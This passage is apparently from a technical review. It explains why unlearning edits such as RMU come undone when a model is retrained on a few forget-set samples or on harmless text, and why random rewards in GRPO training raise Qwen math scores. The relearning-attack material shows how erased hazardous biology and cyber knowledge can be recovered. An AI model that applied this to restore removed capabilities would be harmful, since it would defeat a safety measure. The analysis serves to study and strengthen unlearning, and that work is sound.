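The explanation so far assumes that forgetting moves the network's weights in a random direction. In *Falling towards Forgetfulness*, Stone and Jupp (2008) used the same kind of network but made it forget by shrinking every weight toward zero by the same factor. Relearning some associations then made the network perform worse on the others.

After the shrinkage, every output is too small. Relearning one group of associations adds a pattern of weights that restores that group's outputs. This pattern is unrelated to the other group's correct outputs, so it acts as noise there. In simulations with 100 weights and two groups of 50 associations, the error on the other group rose by about (1 − s)² per association, where s is the fraction of each weight that remains. Halving the weights leaves an average error of 0.25, and relearning one group adds about another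 0.25 to the other group's error.

The same training on the same network can therefore help or harm, depending on the direction of the damage, and high dimension alone does not guarantee recovery.

### The fit to language models

If unlearning were random damage, the n₂/n rule would predict almost no recovery in a large language model. Łucki and colleagues' ten samples contained at most about 10,000 tokens. If each token counts as one association and the model has seven billion weights, n₂/n is about 0.0000014, but the recovered fraction was 0.92. This count is crude because a language model is not linear and each token constrains many outputs at once, but a more generous count would still predict far less recovery than that.

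RMU's noise points almost entirely in one direction, so the network may need repair along only a few directions. *Watch the Weights* (2025) identified such directions from the change in the weights alone. Adjusting the activations along them as the model ran recovered about 77% of its WMDP-Bio performance. Damage along one direction can be repaired with very little data if the data strongly involve that direction. Hinton and Plaut's calculation for zeros and ones shows the same effect on a small scale, where repairing one association helps repair another because of what their inputs have in common.

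*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* measured this concentration in Llama-3.1-8B. It sorted the directions in the model's internal activations by how much the activations vary along them. A few dominant directions account for most of the variation, and unlearning mainly changed these. Retraining often reversed more than 90% of the change along the dominant directions and much less along the minor ones. The paper derives an approximate rule for the share of the change that retraining reverses along one direction:

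share reversed ≈ 1 − exp(−c × variance along that direction × number of training steps)

Here c is a positive constant. If one direction has 100 times the variance of another, then by the time retraining has reversed 90% of the change along the high-variance direction, it has reversed only about 2% along the other.

This evidence is limited because the retraining used part of the forget set, and because the derivation assumes that the retraining text has the same dominant directions as the forgotten text, which may be only partly true of Wikipedia. Basing the unlearning on minor directions, as the theory suggests, also barely helped RMU by itself, lowering cybersecurity accuracy after retraining from 54.6% to 53.9%. It helped more when combined with another technique that also keeps the dominant directions out of the weight updates, lowering accuracy after retraining from 50.5% to 43.3%.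 Concentration in dominant directions is therefore unlikely to be RMU's only weakness.

### Why harmless training would undo the edit

Training changes a model's weights only to reduce errors on the training data. Training on harmless text can therefore directly reverse an unlearning edit only if the edit made the model worse at predicting that text.

*When Forgotten Facts Return* (Fazel, Maheri and Haddadi, 2026) traced this process in knowledge-graph embeddings, models that represent each person, place or thing as a list of numbers and use the lists to score possible facts. To make the model forget where someone was born, an unlearning method changes that person's list, which also makes the model less accurate on other facts about the person. Later training on those other facts restores that accuracy by moving the list back, which also restores the birthplace. On one standard graph, a model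 treated with a recent unlearning method regained about 76% of the erased knowledge, beyond what a model retrained without the facts could infer from the rest of the graph.

In a linear approximation, the fraction of an edit that survives later training along a given direction is

surviving fraction = σ ÷ (λ + σ)

λ measures how strongly a movement in that direction affects the model's scores on the new training data, and σ is larger when training is shorter. With σ = 1, an edit along a direction with λ = 9 keeps 10% of its size, and one with λ = 0.1 keeps 91%. An edit along a direction with no effect on the training data survives completely. Fazel and colleagues built an unlearning method that predicts this response and favours edits that later training will leave alone. It cut the excess recovery from 76% to about 37%.

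RMU probably leaves similar errors for later training to repair. Its noise can start at a fragment such as "vir", and many words in general biology papers contain such fragments. Each of these words would cause a large error in the unlearned model's predictions, and training could reduce all these errors most quickly by weakening the noise. This would explain how so few samples can restore so much knowledge, although nobody has traced the process in RMU step by step. Yoon and colleagues' result on TOFU fits the same pattern, because questions about other authors' names contain the phrase that unlearning had suppressed.

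Edits should last longer if they are made to weights that training on the harmless data hardly changes. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) point out that training barely changes a weight if its input is close to zero on the training text. They compared RMU with a method that deletes weights used more on the forget set than on the retain set. After RMU, training a 14-billion-weight Qwen model on retain data alone raised its WMDP-Cyber accuracy from 47.9% to 55.2%, closing about 70% of the gap to the reference score of 58.3%. After the deletions, accuracy barely changed with the same training, going from 42.9% to 41.7%. But the deletions also lowered the model's MMLU score from 78.8% to 66.8%.

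In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer networks to recognise logical clauses, such as "these four inputs are all on", then erased one clause and tracked how the weights moved during further training. One erasure method trains a copy of the network more heavily on the clause and subtracts the resulting weight change from the original network. After this erasure, training only on other clauses restored the missing one in 83% of runs. On average, between 96% and 100% of the weight movement lay along the line of the erasure edit, far more than random drift would produce. This measure doesn't distinguish forward from backward movement, but the return of the clause suggests that the weights moved back.

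Kodama and colleagues also trained a student network to imitate the original on data without the target clause. Training this student on the other clauses never restored the missing one, because its weights did not contain the old structure for training to reactivate.

A model's old behaviour can also return when its weights barely move back towards their original values. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) examined models whose developers had changed their behaviour by building a chosen direction into the weights. Fine-tuning sometimes undid much of the change in behaviour, yet it reversed only 0.4% of the weight edit on average and never more than 2%. It altered the edited direction 2.9 times as much as a random one, but about 93% of that change pointed away from the path that would have cancelled the edit. An investigator therefore cannot rule out reactivation by showing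 that an edit is still in place.

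## Improving mathematics with random rewards

A mathematics model that improves after training on random rewards has no earlier, better version to compare it with. The evidence for reactivation therefore has to come from how the training works, which models it improves, and how their answers change.

Shao and colleagues ran their main experiments on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model with seven billion weights that Alibaba's Qwen team specialised for mathematics. They trained it with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm used to train DeepSeek-R1. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, Gupta and Joshi (2026) credit DeepSeek-R1 with making RLVR popular.

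### How GRPO works

For each problem, GRPO goes through four steps:

1. The model writes a group of answers to the problem, with enough randomness that they differ. Shao and colleagues used groups of 16.
2. A program scores each answer. In ordinary RLVR, the reward r is 1 if the final answer matches the key and 0 if it doesn't.
3. GRPO compares each answer with its group by computing an advantage, A = (r − mean reward in the group) ÷ (standard deviation of the rewards in the group).
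4. Training raises the probability of every token in answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of every token in answers with a negative one.

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the advantage is 1.73 for each correct answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. The advantages in a group always add up to zero. If all 16 answers are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the problem has no effect on the model.

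One batch of answers usually serves for several updates. Shao and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each of 64 problems and split the 1,024 answers into eight updates. From the second update on, the current model differs from the one that wrote the answers, and GRPO limits how much use it makes of them. For each token it computes the ratio

ρ = token's probability now ÷ its probability when the model wrote the answer

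and training maximises the smaller of ρ × A and clip(ρ) × A, where clip(ρ) keeps ρ between 0.8 and 1.2. A positive advantage therefore stops pushing a token up once its probability has risen by more than 20%, and a negative advantage stops pushing it down once its probability has fallen by more than 20%. The clip never blocks a push back toward the starting value.

### Which rewards helped which models

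Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training. Shao and colleagues trained it for 300 steps on a separate set of problems, using five kinds of reward:

| Reward | Answers that earn a 1 | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | Those that match the key | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | Those that match the untrained model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| Wrong labels | Those that match a majority answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
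| Random | Each answer with probability one half | 21.4 |
| Format | Those that put something in the box for the final answer | 13.8 |

Random rewards are the hardest to explain because a coin toss favours no answer over any other. The other rewards all depend on the answer, so they can push the model in a definite direction even when they reward incorrect mathematics. Majority answers are often right. When the labels are wrong, Shao and colleagues suggest that many are still close to the truth, and that a model can match any label only if it produces an answer the program can read. Format rewards train the model to follow its instructions.

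The probability of a reward doesn't have to be 0.5. Values of 0.7, 0.3 and even 0.001 all led to gains of about 15 to 20 points, though at different speeds. At 0.001, only 1.6% of groups of 16 answers contain a reward, so on average about one of the 64 problems in a batch affects training. A probability of zero changed nothing, as expected from the formula for the advantage.

On AIME 2024, a harder competition with 30 questions, random rewards added 10.2 points and correct rewards added 15.3. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the model, rewards other than the correct ones changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points. This is one reason to suspect that the model had memorised test questions.

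Other model families responded differently. OLMo2-7B, from the Allen Institute for AI, started at 9.0% and improved substantially only with correct rewards. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, from Meta, started at 36.8%, gained from informative rewards, and stayed flat or got worse with the others. Even within the Qwen family, random rewards were less reliable than the other rewards. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B needed about 100 steps before random rewards helped, and the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B clearly improved only with the non-random ones. Almost none of the rewards had much effect on models that had already been through reinforcement learning. In the latest version of the paper, from February 2026, Shao and colleagues therefore recommend testing new training methods on several model families.

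### Why random rewards should cancel out

When a good model is trained with random rewards, most of the answers rewarded are correct, but so are most of the answers penalised. If 12 of 16 answers are right, a fair coin rewards about six of the 12 and gives the other six negative advantages. The pushes toward and away from correct answers cancel, so the fact that most rewarded answers are correct does not explain why random rewards would help.

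The same holds for every other property of an answer. Let ∇ρ be the change in the weights that would raise a token's probability fastest. Without the clip, each token contributes A × ∇ρ to the update. A coin toss takes no account of the answer, so A is independent of ∇ρ, and the average contribution is

average of A × ∇ρ = (average of A) × (average of ∇ρ) = 0

Gupta and Joshi describe a more general rule for unreliable rewards. Errors that depend only on whether the answer is correct multiply the useful signal by

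J = 1 − (share of wrong answers rewarded) − (share of correct answers not rewarded)

If every answer earns a reward with probability γ, then J = 1 − γ − (1 − γ) = 0, whatever γ is. Two of the reviewed experiments fit this rule. Rad and others trained a model to write programs at J = 0, and it learned nothing. Lv and others reversed the rewards on a share of the questions. With 40% reversed, Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, close to the 75.9% it reached with clean rewards. With 50% reversed, it learned nothing.

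Even when the average update from random rewards is zero, each update moves the model in a direction that depends on chance, and hundreds of updates can move it far from where it started. A single run that improves is therefore weak evidence of a systematic effect, and comparisons need several runs with different random seeds.

### How the clip can favour likely tokens

The clip breaks the cancellation because it removes some pushes and leaves others. Let μ be the average upward push from positive advantages. With random rewards, negative advantages push down by the same amount on average. Shao and colleagues derive what remains after clipping:

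| Token's probability relative to its starting value | Push from positive advantages | Push from negative advantages | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 20% lower (ρ < 0.8) | +μ | 0, clipped | Up |
| Within 20% | +μ | −μ | None |
| More than 20% higher (ρ > 1.2) | 0, clipped | −μ | Down |

The clip thus tends to return a token to within 20% of its starting probability. This range is much wider in absolute terms for a likely token than for an unlikely one.

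A token with a starting probability of 0.85, for example, has a range of 0.68 to 1.02. It can never reach the upper limit because no probability can exceed 1. If random updates raise its probability to 0.95, further updates still cancel out on average, so the gain can persist. If they lower it to 0.65, which is below the range, the average update is upward.

A token that starts with a probability of 0.02 has a range of 0.016 to 0.024. If random updates raise it to 0.026, a gain of only 0.6 percentage points, the average update pushes it back down. A token that starts above 1 ÷ 1.2, or about 0.83, has an upper limit above 1, so it can be pushed back only after it falls, while a less likely token can be pushed back in both directions. Over many batches, the model should grow more confident in what it already tended to write. Shao and colleagues found that the average probability of the tokens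 in the model's answers rose during training with the clip and stayed roughly level without it.

Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, analysed the two limits separately. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads probability over the possible next tokens, so it is low when one token dominates. A pretrained language model usually puts most of its probability on a few tokens, so the tokens that overshoot the upper limit tend to be unlikely ones, and pushing them back down lowers entropy. The lower limit raises entropy by keeping unlikely tokens from becoming even less likely. With the usual settings, the upper limit has the larger effect. The direction of the bias depends on this uneven distribution and would not be the same for every possible model.

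### Writing code without running it

Greater confidence raises a score only if the model's usual approach works. Shao and colleagues identified one such approach in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which they call code reasoning. When asked for the distance between (2, −6) and (−4, 3), the model writes a short Python program, then writes "output: 10.816653826391969" and concludes that the answer is 3√13. The decimal is correct, even though the model cannot run the program and has to generate the number itself, token by token.

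Before training, 65.0% of the model's MATH-500 answers contained Python. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. Random rewards gradually raised the share with Python to 95.6%. If the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, the new score would be

0.956 × 60.9% + 0.044 × 28.0% ≈ 59.5%

which is a gain of about 10 points, or roughly half of the 21.4. This is only a rough guide, because the problems that the model first tackled in words may differ in difficulty from those it tackled in code. A problem-by-problem count, averaged over several kinds of reward, attributes 58.3% of the gain to problems where the model switched from words to code. Another 21.4% came from problems where it used words both times.

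Shao and colleagues also induced code reasoning directly, by making the model begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python". Its score rose from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training. This 15.0-point gain is 70% as large as the gain from random rewards. The added sentence can't teach the model competition mathematics, so this is strong evidence of reactivation. It also means the model's starting score understated its ability.

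The same sentence hurt models for which code was a poor approach, lowering Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score by 21.6 points and Qwen2.5-7B's by 19.4. Qwen2.5-7B already wrote code in 92.2% of its answers, but was right only 39.9% of the time with code, compared with 61.5% without. When training improved this model, 93.9% of the gain came from problems where it switched from code to words. OLMo2-7B and the Llama models wrote no code before training. This could explain why the model families respond so differently, since clipping reinforces existing habits whether or not they help.

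Code reasoning can't explain all of the gains. When Shao and colleagues rewarded only answers without Python, format rewards no longer improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but wrong labels still produced their full gain on MATH-500. Rewarding answers just for avoiding heavy repetition also raised the scores of both Qwen2.5-Math models. Random rewards may strengthen several useful behaviors at once.

### Training without the clip

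If the clip causes the gain, training without it should produce no gain. Shao and colleagues removed the clip's effect in three ways. The first was to delete it from the program. The other two each changed a different batch size so that each batch of answers was used for only one update, which keeps ρ at 1. None of the three gave a reliable improvement over 650 steps, whereas training with the clip gained about 21 points.

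The two batch-size changes also cut the number of updates to an eighth, so less training could partly explain the flat result. Removing the clip kept the number of updates the same but made the runs erratic, with some seeds reaching high scores and others getting worse.

In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the same model with the same main settings and reached the opposite conclusion. They also tested R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1.

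| Model and experiment | With the clip | Without the clip |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (Shao and colleagues) | Consistent gains | No gain on average, but high scores in some runs |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (Chen and colleagues) | Accuracy can decline | Accuracy often improves |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B (Chen and colleagues) | Accuracy improves | From 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, then a collapse around step 150 |

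The two groups' results without the clip are compatible, since both saw some runs improve. With the clip, Shao and colleagues found a dependable gain, but Chen and colleagues did not. This may be partly because Chen and colleagues used a different training prompt, and this model's performance depends heavily on the prompt.

Chen and colleagues also found that the clip affected about 0.1% of tokens on average and never more than 0.2%. They calculate from their settings that the ordinary part of the training signal was at least 17 times as large as the clip's correction, and conclude that the clip provides no meaningful learning signal.

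This comparison is weaker than it looks because it considers the size of the two parts but ignores their direction. With random rewards, the ordinary part averages zero, so its sum grows with the square root of the number of updates, while the sum of pushes in a constant direction grows in proportion to that number. If the ratio were exactly 17 and the clip always pushed the same way, the clip's total would catch up after about 17², or 289, updates. A small share of tokens could also matter a great deal, since it takes only a few to decide to start writing Python. The runs that improved without the clip are better evidence against Shao and colleagues' explanation.

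*Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) is sometimes relevant to this dispute, but it rewards answers for their format and length rather than at random. Its gains persist with the clip disabled. Because its rewards depend on the answer, they can push the model in a definite direction without the clip.

These experiments show that a model can gain from random rewards without the clip, although the clip may make the gain more dependable in some set-ups. Without it, random updates might by chance lead the model to use code in nearly every answer. Later random rewards would then have little effect on code use, because the sampled answers would hardly differ in that respect. This would explain why some unclipped runs rise and stay high, but nobody has tested it directly.

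### Does greater confidence cause the gain?

Park and colleagues think falling entropy is what consistently drives improvement from random rewards. Chen and colleagues found that entropy fell with the clip but rose without it, and that accuracy could improve in both cases. Falling entropy therefore can't be necessary for the gain.

They explain the rise with a calculation for a model that chooses between two options. Without clipping, random rewards lower the model's entropy on average if the probability of the first option is between 0.176 and 0.824, and raise it if the probability is outside that range. Pretrained models often give one next token a very high probability, so random updates tend to raise their entropy.

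Lower entropy isn't sufficient either, since a model can become more confident in wrong answers. When Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on harder problems from past AIME competitions, its accuracy fluctuated and improved little. R1-Distill-Llama-8B and QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model from the Qwen team, made steady early gains on the same problems.

### Misassigned rewards

Chen and colleagues propose instead that strong models benefit because random rewards do them less damage. Suppose c of the G answers in a group are correct. To measure the push toward correct answers, they take each correct answer's reward minus the group mean and add up the results. With correct rewards, the total is c × (1 − c/G). Random rewards misassign some of this, and the average loss is

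c × (G − c) ÷ G

with a variance of c × (G − c) ÷ 4G. For groups of 16, the formulas give:

| Correct answers | Push with correct rewards | Average loss with random rewards | Standard deviation of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| 12 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0.87 |
| 14 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 0.66 |

The last column helps explain why accuracy fluctuates less in strong models. But the second and third columns are identical, because c × (1 − c/G) equals c × (G − c) ÷ G. On average, random rewards remove the entire push toward correct answers, however strong the model is. The account shows why random rewards might harm a strong model less, but not why they would improve it.

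The formulas also give the same values for a model with two correct answers out of 16 as for one with 14. To distinguish these cases, Chen and colleagues prove a further result for models that are right more than half the time. As these models improve, a shrinking share of the loss comes from groups where the wrong answers that earn a reward outnumber the correct answers that miss one. They infer from this that strong models are more likely to gain, and their experiments support the inference.

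In those experiments, R1-Distill-Llama-8B improved about as much as Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while the weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not. This is evidence that the effect isn't specific to Qwen. Memorisation could still explain the Llama model's improvement, because Chen and colleagues state that its base model and teacher both show signs of having been trained on MATH-500. The random rewards could also have reactivated reasoning habits that the model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1.

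### The same answers, different models

If the benefit depended only on how many correct answers happened to earn rewards, two models trained on the same answers with the same rewards should gain equally. Mao and colleagues tested this with two checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of pretraining and one from five billion tokens into mid-training, a phase that uses selected, more task-focused data. Each checkpoint generated a set of answers to synthetic arithmetic problems. They then trained each checkpoint on each set, with 16 runs for each combination.

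| Checkpoint that wrote the answers | Checkpoint trained on them | Score before (%) | Average gain (points) | Best final score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5 | 0.6 | 9.5 |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5 | 4.5 | 80.0 |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5 | 2.9 | 14.0 |
| Later | Later | 13.5 | 13.7 | 57.0 |

Both checkpoints gained more from the later one's answers, which fits Chen and colleagues' account. But the later checkpoint gained more from either set, which their account can't explain. The 80.0% run used answers from a checkpoint that is right 2.5% of the time, with rewards that carried no information about which answers were right. The training data could hardly have supplied the skill, so most of it must have come from the checkpoint being trained.

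The average gain in that row was only 4.5 points, however, so the best run is far from typical. Identifying that run also requires the correct answers, which the training was designed to exclude. Choosing one run in 16 provides at most four bits of information, far too little to teach arithmetic, but it exaggerates the usual effect.

The prompt also mattered. Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens and used a checkpoint from later in mid-training, which started at 20.5%. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning, the best of 32 runs ended at 68.5%. When they removed the instruction too, every measurement stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The instruction contains no arithmetic, but it leads the model to produce the kind of answer that random updates can strengthen.

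They also followed OLMo-2-7B through its training. Early in pretraining, neither correct nor random rewards helped. By the end of pretraining, correct rewards raised the score by an average of 79.5 points and random rewards by 4.3. Five billion tokens into mid-training, the average gain from random rewards reached 26.8 points, because four of the eight runs ended between 59.0% and 77.5%. That gain didn't last, and across 12 mid-training checkpoints the average ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 at only three.

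The newer OLMo-3-7B followed a similar sequence, and large gains from random rewards appeared later in mid-training. SmolLM2-1.7B, a smaller model, never reached the point of large gains. Whether random rewards help depends on the task and the stage of training as well as the model family, so Shao and colleagues' negative result for OLMo2-7B on MATH-500 is less general than it appears.

These results support reactivation, but they don't establish what abilities the models already had. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the training may only teach a model to choose more reliably among answers it could already produce. That would be a real improvement, but a narrower one than bringing out a hidden understanding of arithmetic.

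### Changes inside the model

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for the cause of the gains inside Qwen models. It reports that training with spurious rewards acts through two groups of layers, which it names the Functional Anchor and the Structural Adapter, to switch the model from reasoning to recalling memorised answers. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) also attributes the gains to memorised test questions.

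To test the mechanism, *Spurious Rewards Paradox* counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. This assumes part of what the tests are meant to show, because a question the model newly solved by writing code would also count as leaked. Mao and colleagues used newly generated arithmetic problems, so memorised test questions can't explain the gains they found. But those problems are easier than MATH-500 and the model is different, so it is still unclear how much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's 21.4-point gain came from memory.

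## Checking what the improved score measures

A score can rise without any improvement in the ability under test if the model memorised test questions, if its starting score was measured too low, or if training taught it only the answer format. An investigator should check for these errors first, because most of the checks need no training and a gain that disappears under them needs no further explanation.

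### Starting scores that are too low

A gain is the difference between two scores, so any error in the starting score produces an equally large error in the gain. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu re-examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning, including the one on random rewards, one that trained on a single example and three that rewarded a model for its own confidence. They compared each paper's score for the untrained model with the developer's official figure or a standardised evaluation. Most of the starting scores were well below those figures. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the untrained model did when measured properly.

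Shao and colleagues reported that training with random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 from 49.4% to 70.8%. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) used a standardised evaluation and found that the same model scores 64.3% before any such training. Against that baseline, the gain is 6.5 points rather than 21.4.

The paper on training with one example reported that the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score on MATH-500 rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, according to *Do Recent LLM‑RL Papers Overstate Their Gains?*, Baobao Algorithm Notes' summary of the re-examination. Shao and colleagues, the Spurious Rewards team, raised the same model's score by 24.2 points just by adding the sentence about solving the problem in Python. The set-ups may differ, but a prompt alone produced a gain nearly two thirds as large.

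The causes are ordinary details of the test setup. The prompt may not suit the model, the grading program may fail to recognise correct answers, or a low limit on answer length may cut solutions off before the final line. The temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token, may differ from the developer's recommendation. Official scores often come from few-shot prompts, which include some worked examples. Chandak and colleagues concede that comparing these with scores obtained without examples is not entirely fair, but argue that if training improves reasoning, it should at least help more than a few examples in the prompt.

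A more serious objection is that the comparison used published scores and did not rerun the trained models. A better evaluation might have raised the trained model's score as much as the untrained one's, leaving the gain unchanged. The prompt experiments by Shao and colleagues suggest otherwise. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several prompts, three of which gave starting scores of 49.4%, 55.8% and 63.2%, and the model reached similar final scores with all three. A better prompt therefore raised the starting score much more than the final score. If random rewards lead to about 70.8% with each prompt, the gain from the highest of these starting scores is only 7.6 points.

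The score after training can be wrong too. OpenRS3-1.5B, a small model trained by reinforcement learning, had a reported score of 46.7% on AIME 2024, but Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 29.7%. They measured 37.0% for another such model, DeepScaleR-1.5B, which had a reported score of 43.1%. AIME 2024 has 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points. When they changed only the random seed, scores varied with a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points, and scores on small tests such as this one varied most. They recommend averaging at least 30 runs. If the standard deviation is 5 points, averaging 30 runs reduces the uncertainty in the average to 5 ÷ √30, or about 0.9 points.

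### A meaningless prompt

Shao and colleagues also tried putting "Lorem ipsum" text, the Latin-like filler that typesetters use, in front of each question. With this prompt, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 68.8% on MATH-500, which is 19.4 points above its score with the default prompt and only 2 points below its score after training with random rewards.

| Prompt | Score (%) | Answers the program could read (%) | Score among readable answers (%) |
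|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default | 49.4 | 78.9 | 62.6 |
| "Math Problem:" before the question | 55.8 | 72.1 | 77.4 |
| From the SimpleRL-Zoo project | 63.2 | 85.4 | 74.0 |
| From Hochlehnert and colleagues | 61.6 | 93.1 | 66.2 |
| Placeholder text | 68.8 | 84.1 | 81.8 |

The last column divides the score by the share of readable answers, on the assumption that the program marked every unreadable answer wrong.

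A prompt changes no weights and this one contains no mathematics, so the model already had whatever it needed to reach 68.8%. One possible explanation is that the default prompt lowers the model's score and the filler helps by replacing it. *Reasoning or Memorization?*, by Wu, Zhang and colleagues, found a similar problem with Qwen's chat template, the markers that divide a conversation into turns. Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen2.5-7B had not seen the template in pretraining, and using it lowered their MATH-500 scores by about 20 to 28 points. It lowered the scores of models already tuned for conversation by less than 5 points. Much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's gain from reinforcement learning only restored the score it could reach without the template.

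The fair starting score is therefore the untrained model's best score with any reasonable prompt. An investigator should choose that prompt on a separate set of questions, since picking the best of many prompts on the test itself would exaggerate the starting score. Training might explain any gain above that score.

### Learning the answer format

A program that grades mathematics usually looks for the final answer in a fixed place, such as a box at the end. A model that solves the problem but omits the box gets no credit. Training can teach the model to use the box, which raises its score even though it is no better at mathematics.

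With the default prompt, the program could not read 21.1% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers. If training made all of them readable and they were right as often as the rest, the score would rise from 49.4% to 62.6%. This gain of 13.2 points is close to the 13.8 points that Shao and colleagues obtained by rewarding format alone. It would leave about 8 of the 21.4 points gained from random rewards unexplained.

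The close match may be a coincidence. Format rewards stopped helping this model when the reward also required an answer without Python, which would be odd if only the box mattered. The placeholder prompt raised the share of readable answers by only 5.2 percentage points. At the original accuracy of 62.6% among readable answers, that increase accounts for about 3.3 of the 19.4 points (0.052 × 62.6). The prompt with the most readable answers also did not have the highest score.

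In other cases, the answer format explains the entire gain. In one of the seven papers, a model was rewarded for confidence and tested on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The untrained model often failed to follow the required answer format. According to Baobao Algorithm Notes, it scored higher than the trained model when it could put its answers in a box instead.

The remedy is to grade both models again with a program that accepts a correct answer wherever it appears, or to include a few examples of the required format in the prompt. Papers should also report the share of readable answers before and after training, because a large rise in that share is a warning sign.

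### Completing half-shown questions

A model can also score well because its pretraining data included the test questions, a problem researchers call contamination. Many questions from public benchmarks are on the web, sometimes with full solutions, and developers can't easily remove every copy.

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu and colleagues tested for this by giving a model the first 60% of each question and checking whether its continuation exactly matched the remaining 40%. A model that has never seen a question should rarely reproduce its ending, because many different problems can begin the same way.

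| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B: exact completions (%) | Llama-3.1-8B: exact completions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MinervaMath | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B's continuation also contained the correct answer for 53.6% of the shortened MATH-500 questions, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On LiveMathBench, which is newer than the Qwen2.5 models, the figures were 2.0% for Qwen and 1.0% for Llama.

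In one example, the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B was given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". It continued with "it true that 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power?" and then gave the correct answer, 7. Llama generated a different question, about divisors.

The question has to be cut early enough that the model can't easily guess the rest. Given the first 80% of each question, even Llama completed 17.8% of MATH-500 and 5.0% of LiveMathBench, since the last few words of a question are often predictable. Testing the model on questions it cannot have seen shows how many completions to expect from guessing.

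The test is strong evidence that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had memorised many MATH-500 questions, but it doesn't show whether the model recalls the rest of a question and then solves it, or recalls the solution too. Its correct answers to shortened questions fit either possibility.

### Problems generated after the model's release

To keep memorisation from affecting the comparison, *Reasoning or Memorization?* introduced RandomCalculation, a set of randomly generated arithmetic problems. Each problem is a calculation of 1 to 20 steps that combines whole numbers up to 100 and fractions, squares and cubes made from them. The set has 1,000 problems of each length, all generated after Qwen2.5's release, so the model could not have memorised them.

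The answers are often long decimals that a model almost never gets exactly right. A reward of 1 or 0 would then be 0 nearly every time and teach nothing, so the researchers gave partial credit. For an output a and a correct answer b, the reward is

r = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| ÷ |b|, 1)

They also add a tiny constant to |b| to avoid dividing by zero. If the correct answer is 100 and the model gives 100.5, the reward is 1 − 0.25 − 0.0025, or about 0.75.

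The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 of the five-step problems and tested it on the other 300, then did the same with ten-step problems. Correct rewards improved it steadily, until its typical answer earned more than the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable improvement. The small gains on five-step problems faded on ten-step ones. When they reversed the rewards so that worse answers earned more, performance collapsed.

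They take this as support for memorisation. They argue that if general mathematical strength had caused Qwen's gains on MATH-500, random rewards should also have helped on fresh problems.

### Memory or a reasoning habit?

Shao and colleagues instead attribute much of the gain to a habit of writing Python that the model can't run. RandomCalculation is a poor test of that explanation. Turning an arithmetic expression into Python is trivial, and the hard part is still working out a long decimal without running the code, so a habit that helps with competition problems could easily be useless here.

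*Reasoning or Memorization?* reports further evidence of memorisation. It compares the model's answers before and after random-reward training, on a scale where 1 means identical text. The overlap was 0.60 for MATH-500 and 0.25 for ten-step arithmetic problems. The paper treats the higher overlap on MATH-500 as a sign that the model was retrieving memorised text. But solutions to a competition problem tend to share standard steps, while a single different digit early in a long calculation changes most of what follows. Some of the difference would probably appear without any memorisation.

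*Spurious Rewards Paradox* reports that training with spurious rewards made the model better at predicting the answers but worse at predicting the questions. This fits the paper's explanation that the model switched to recall. But GRPO trains a model only on its own answers, so other kinds of reward might also make it worse at predicting questions.

The MinervaMath results fit poorly with the memory explanation. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete only 0.4% of the benchmark's questions, yet *Spurious Rewards Paradox* lists MinervaMath and MATH-500 as the two benchmarks where scores shifted most after spurious rewards. The model might have seen the MinervaMath problems in other wording, which an exact-match test would miss. The same training made little difference on LiveMathBench, where memory is unlikely to help.

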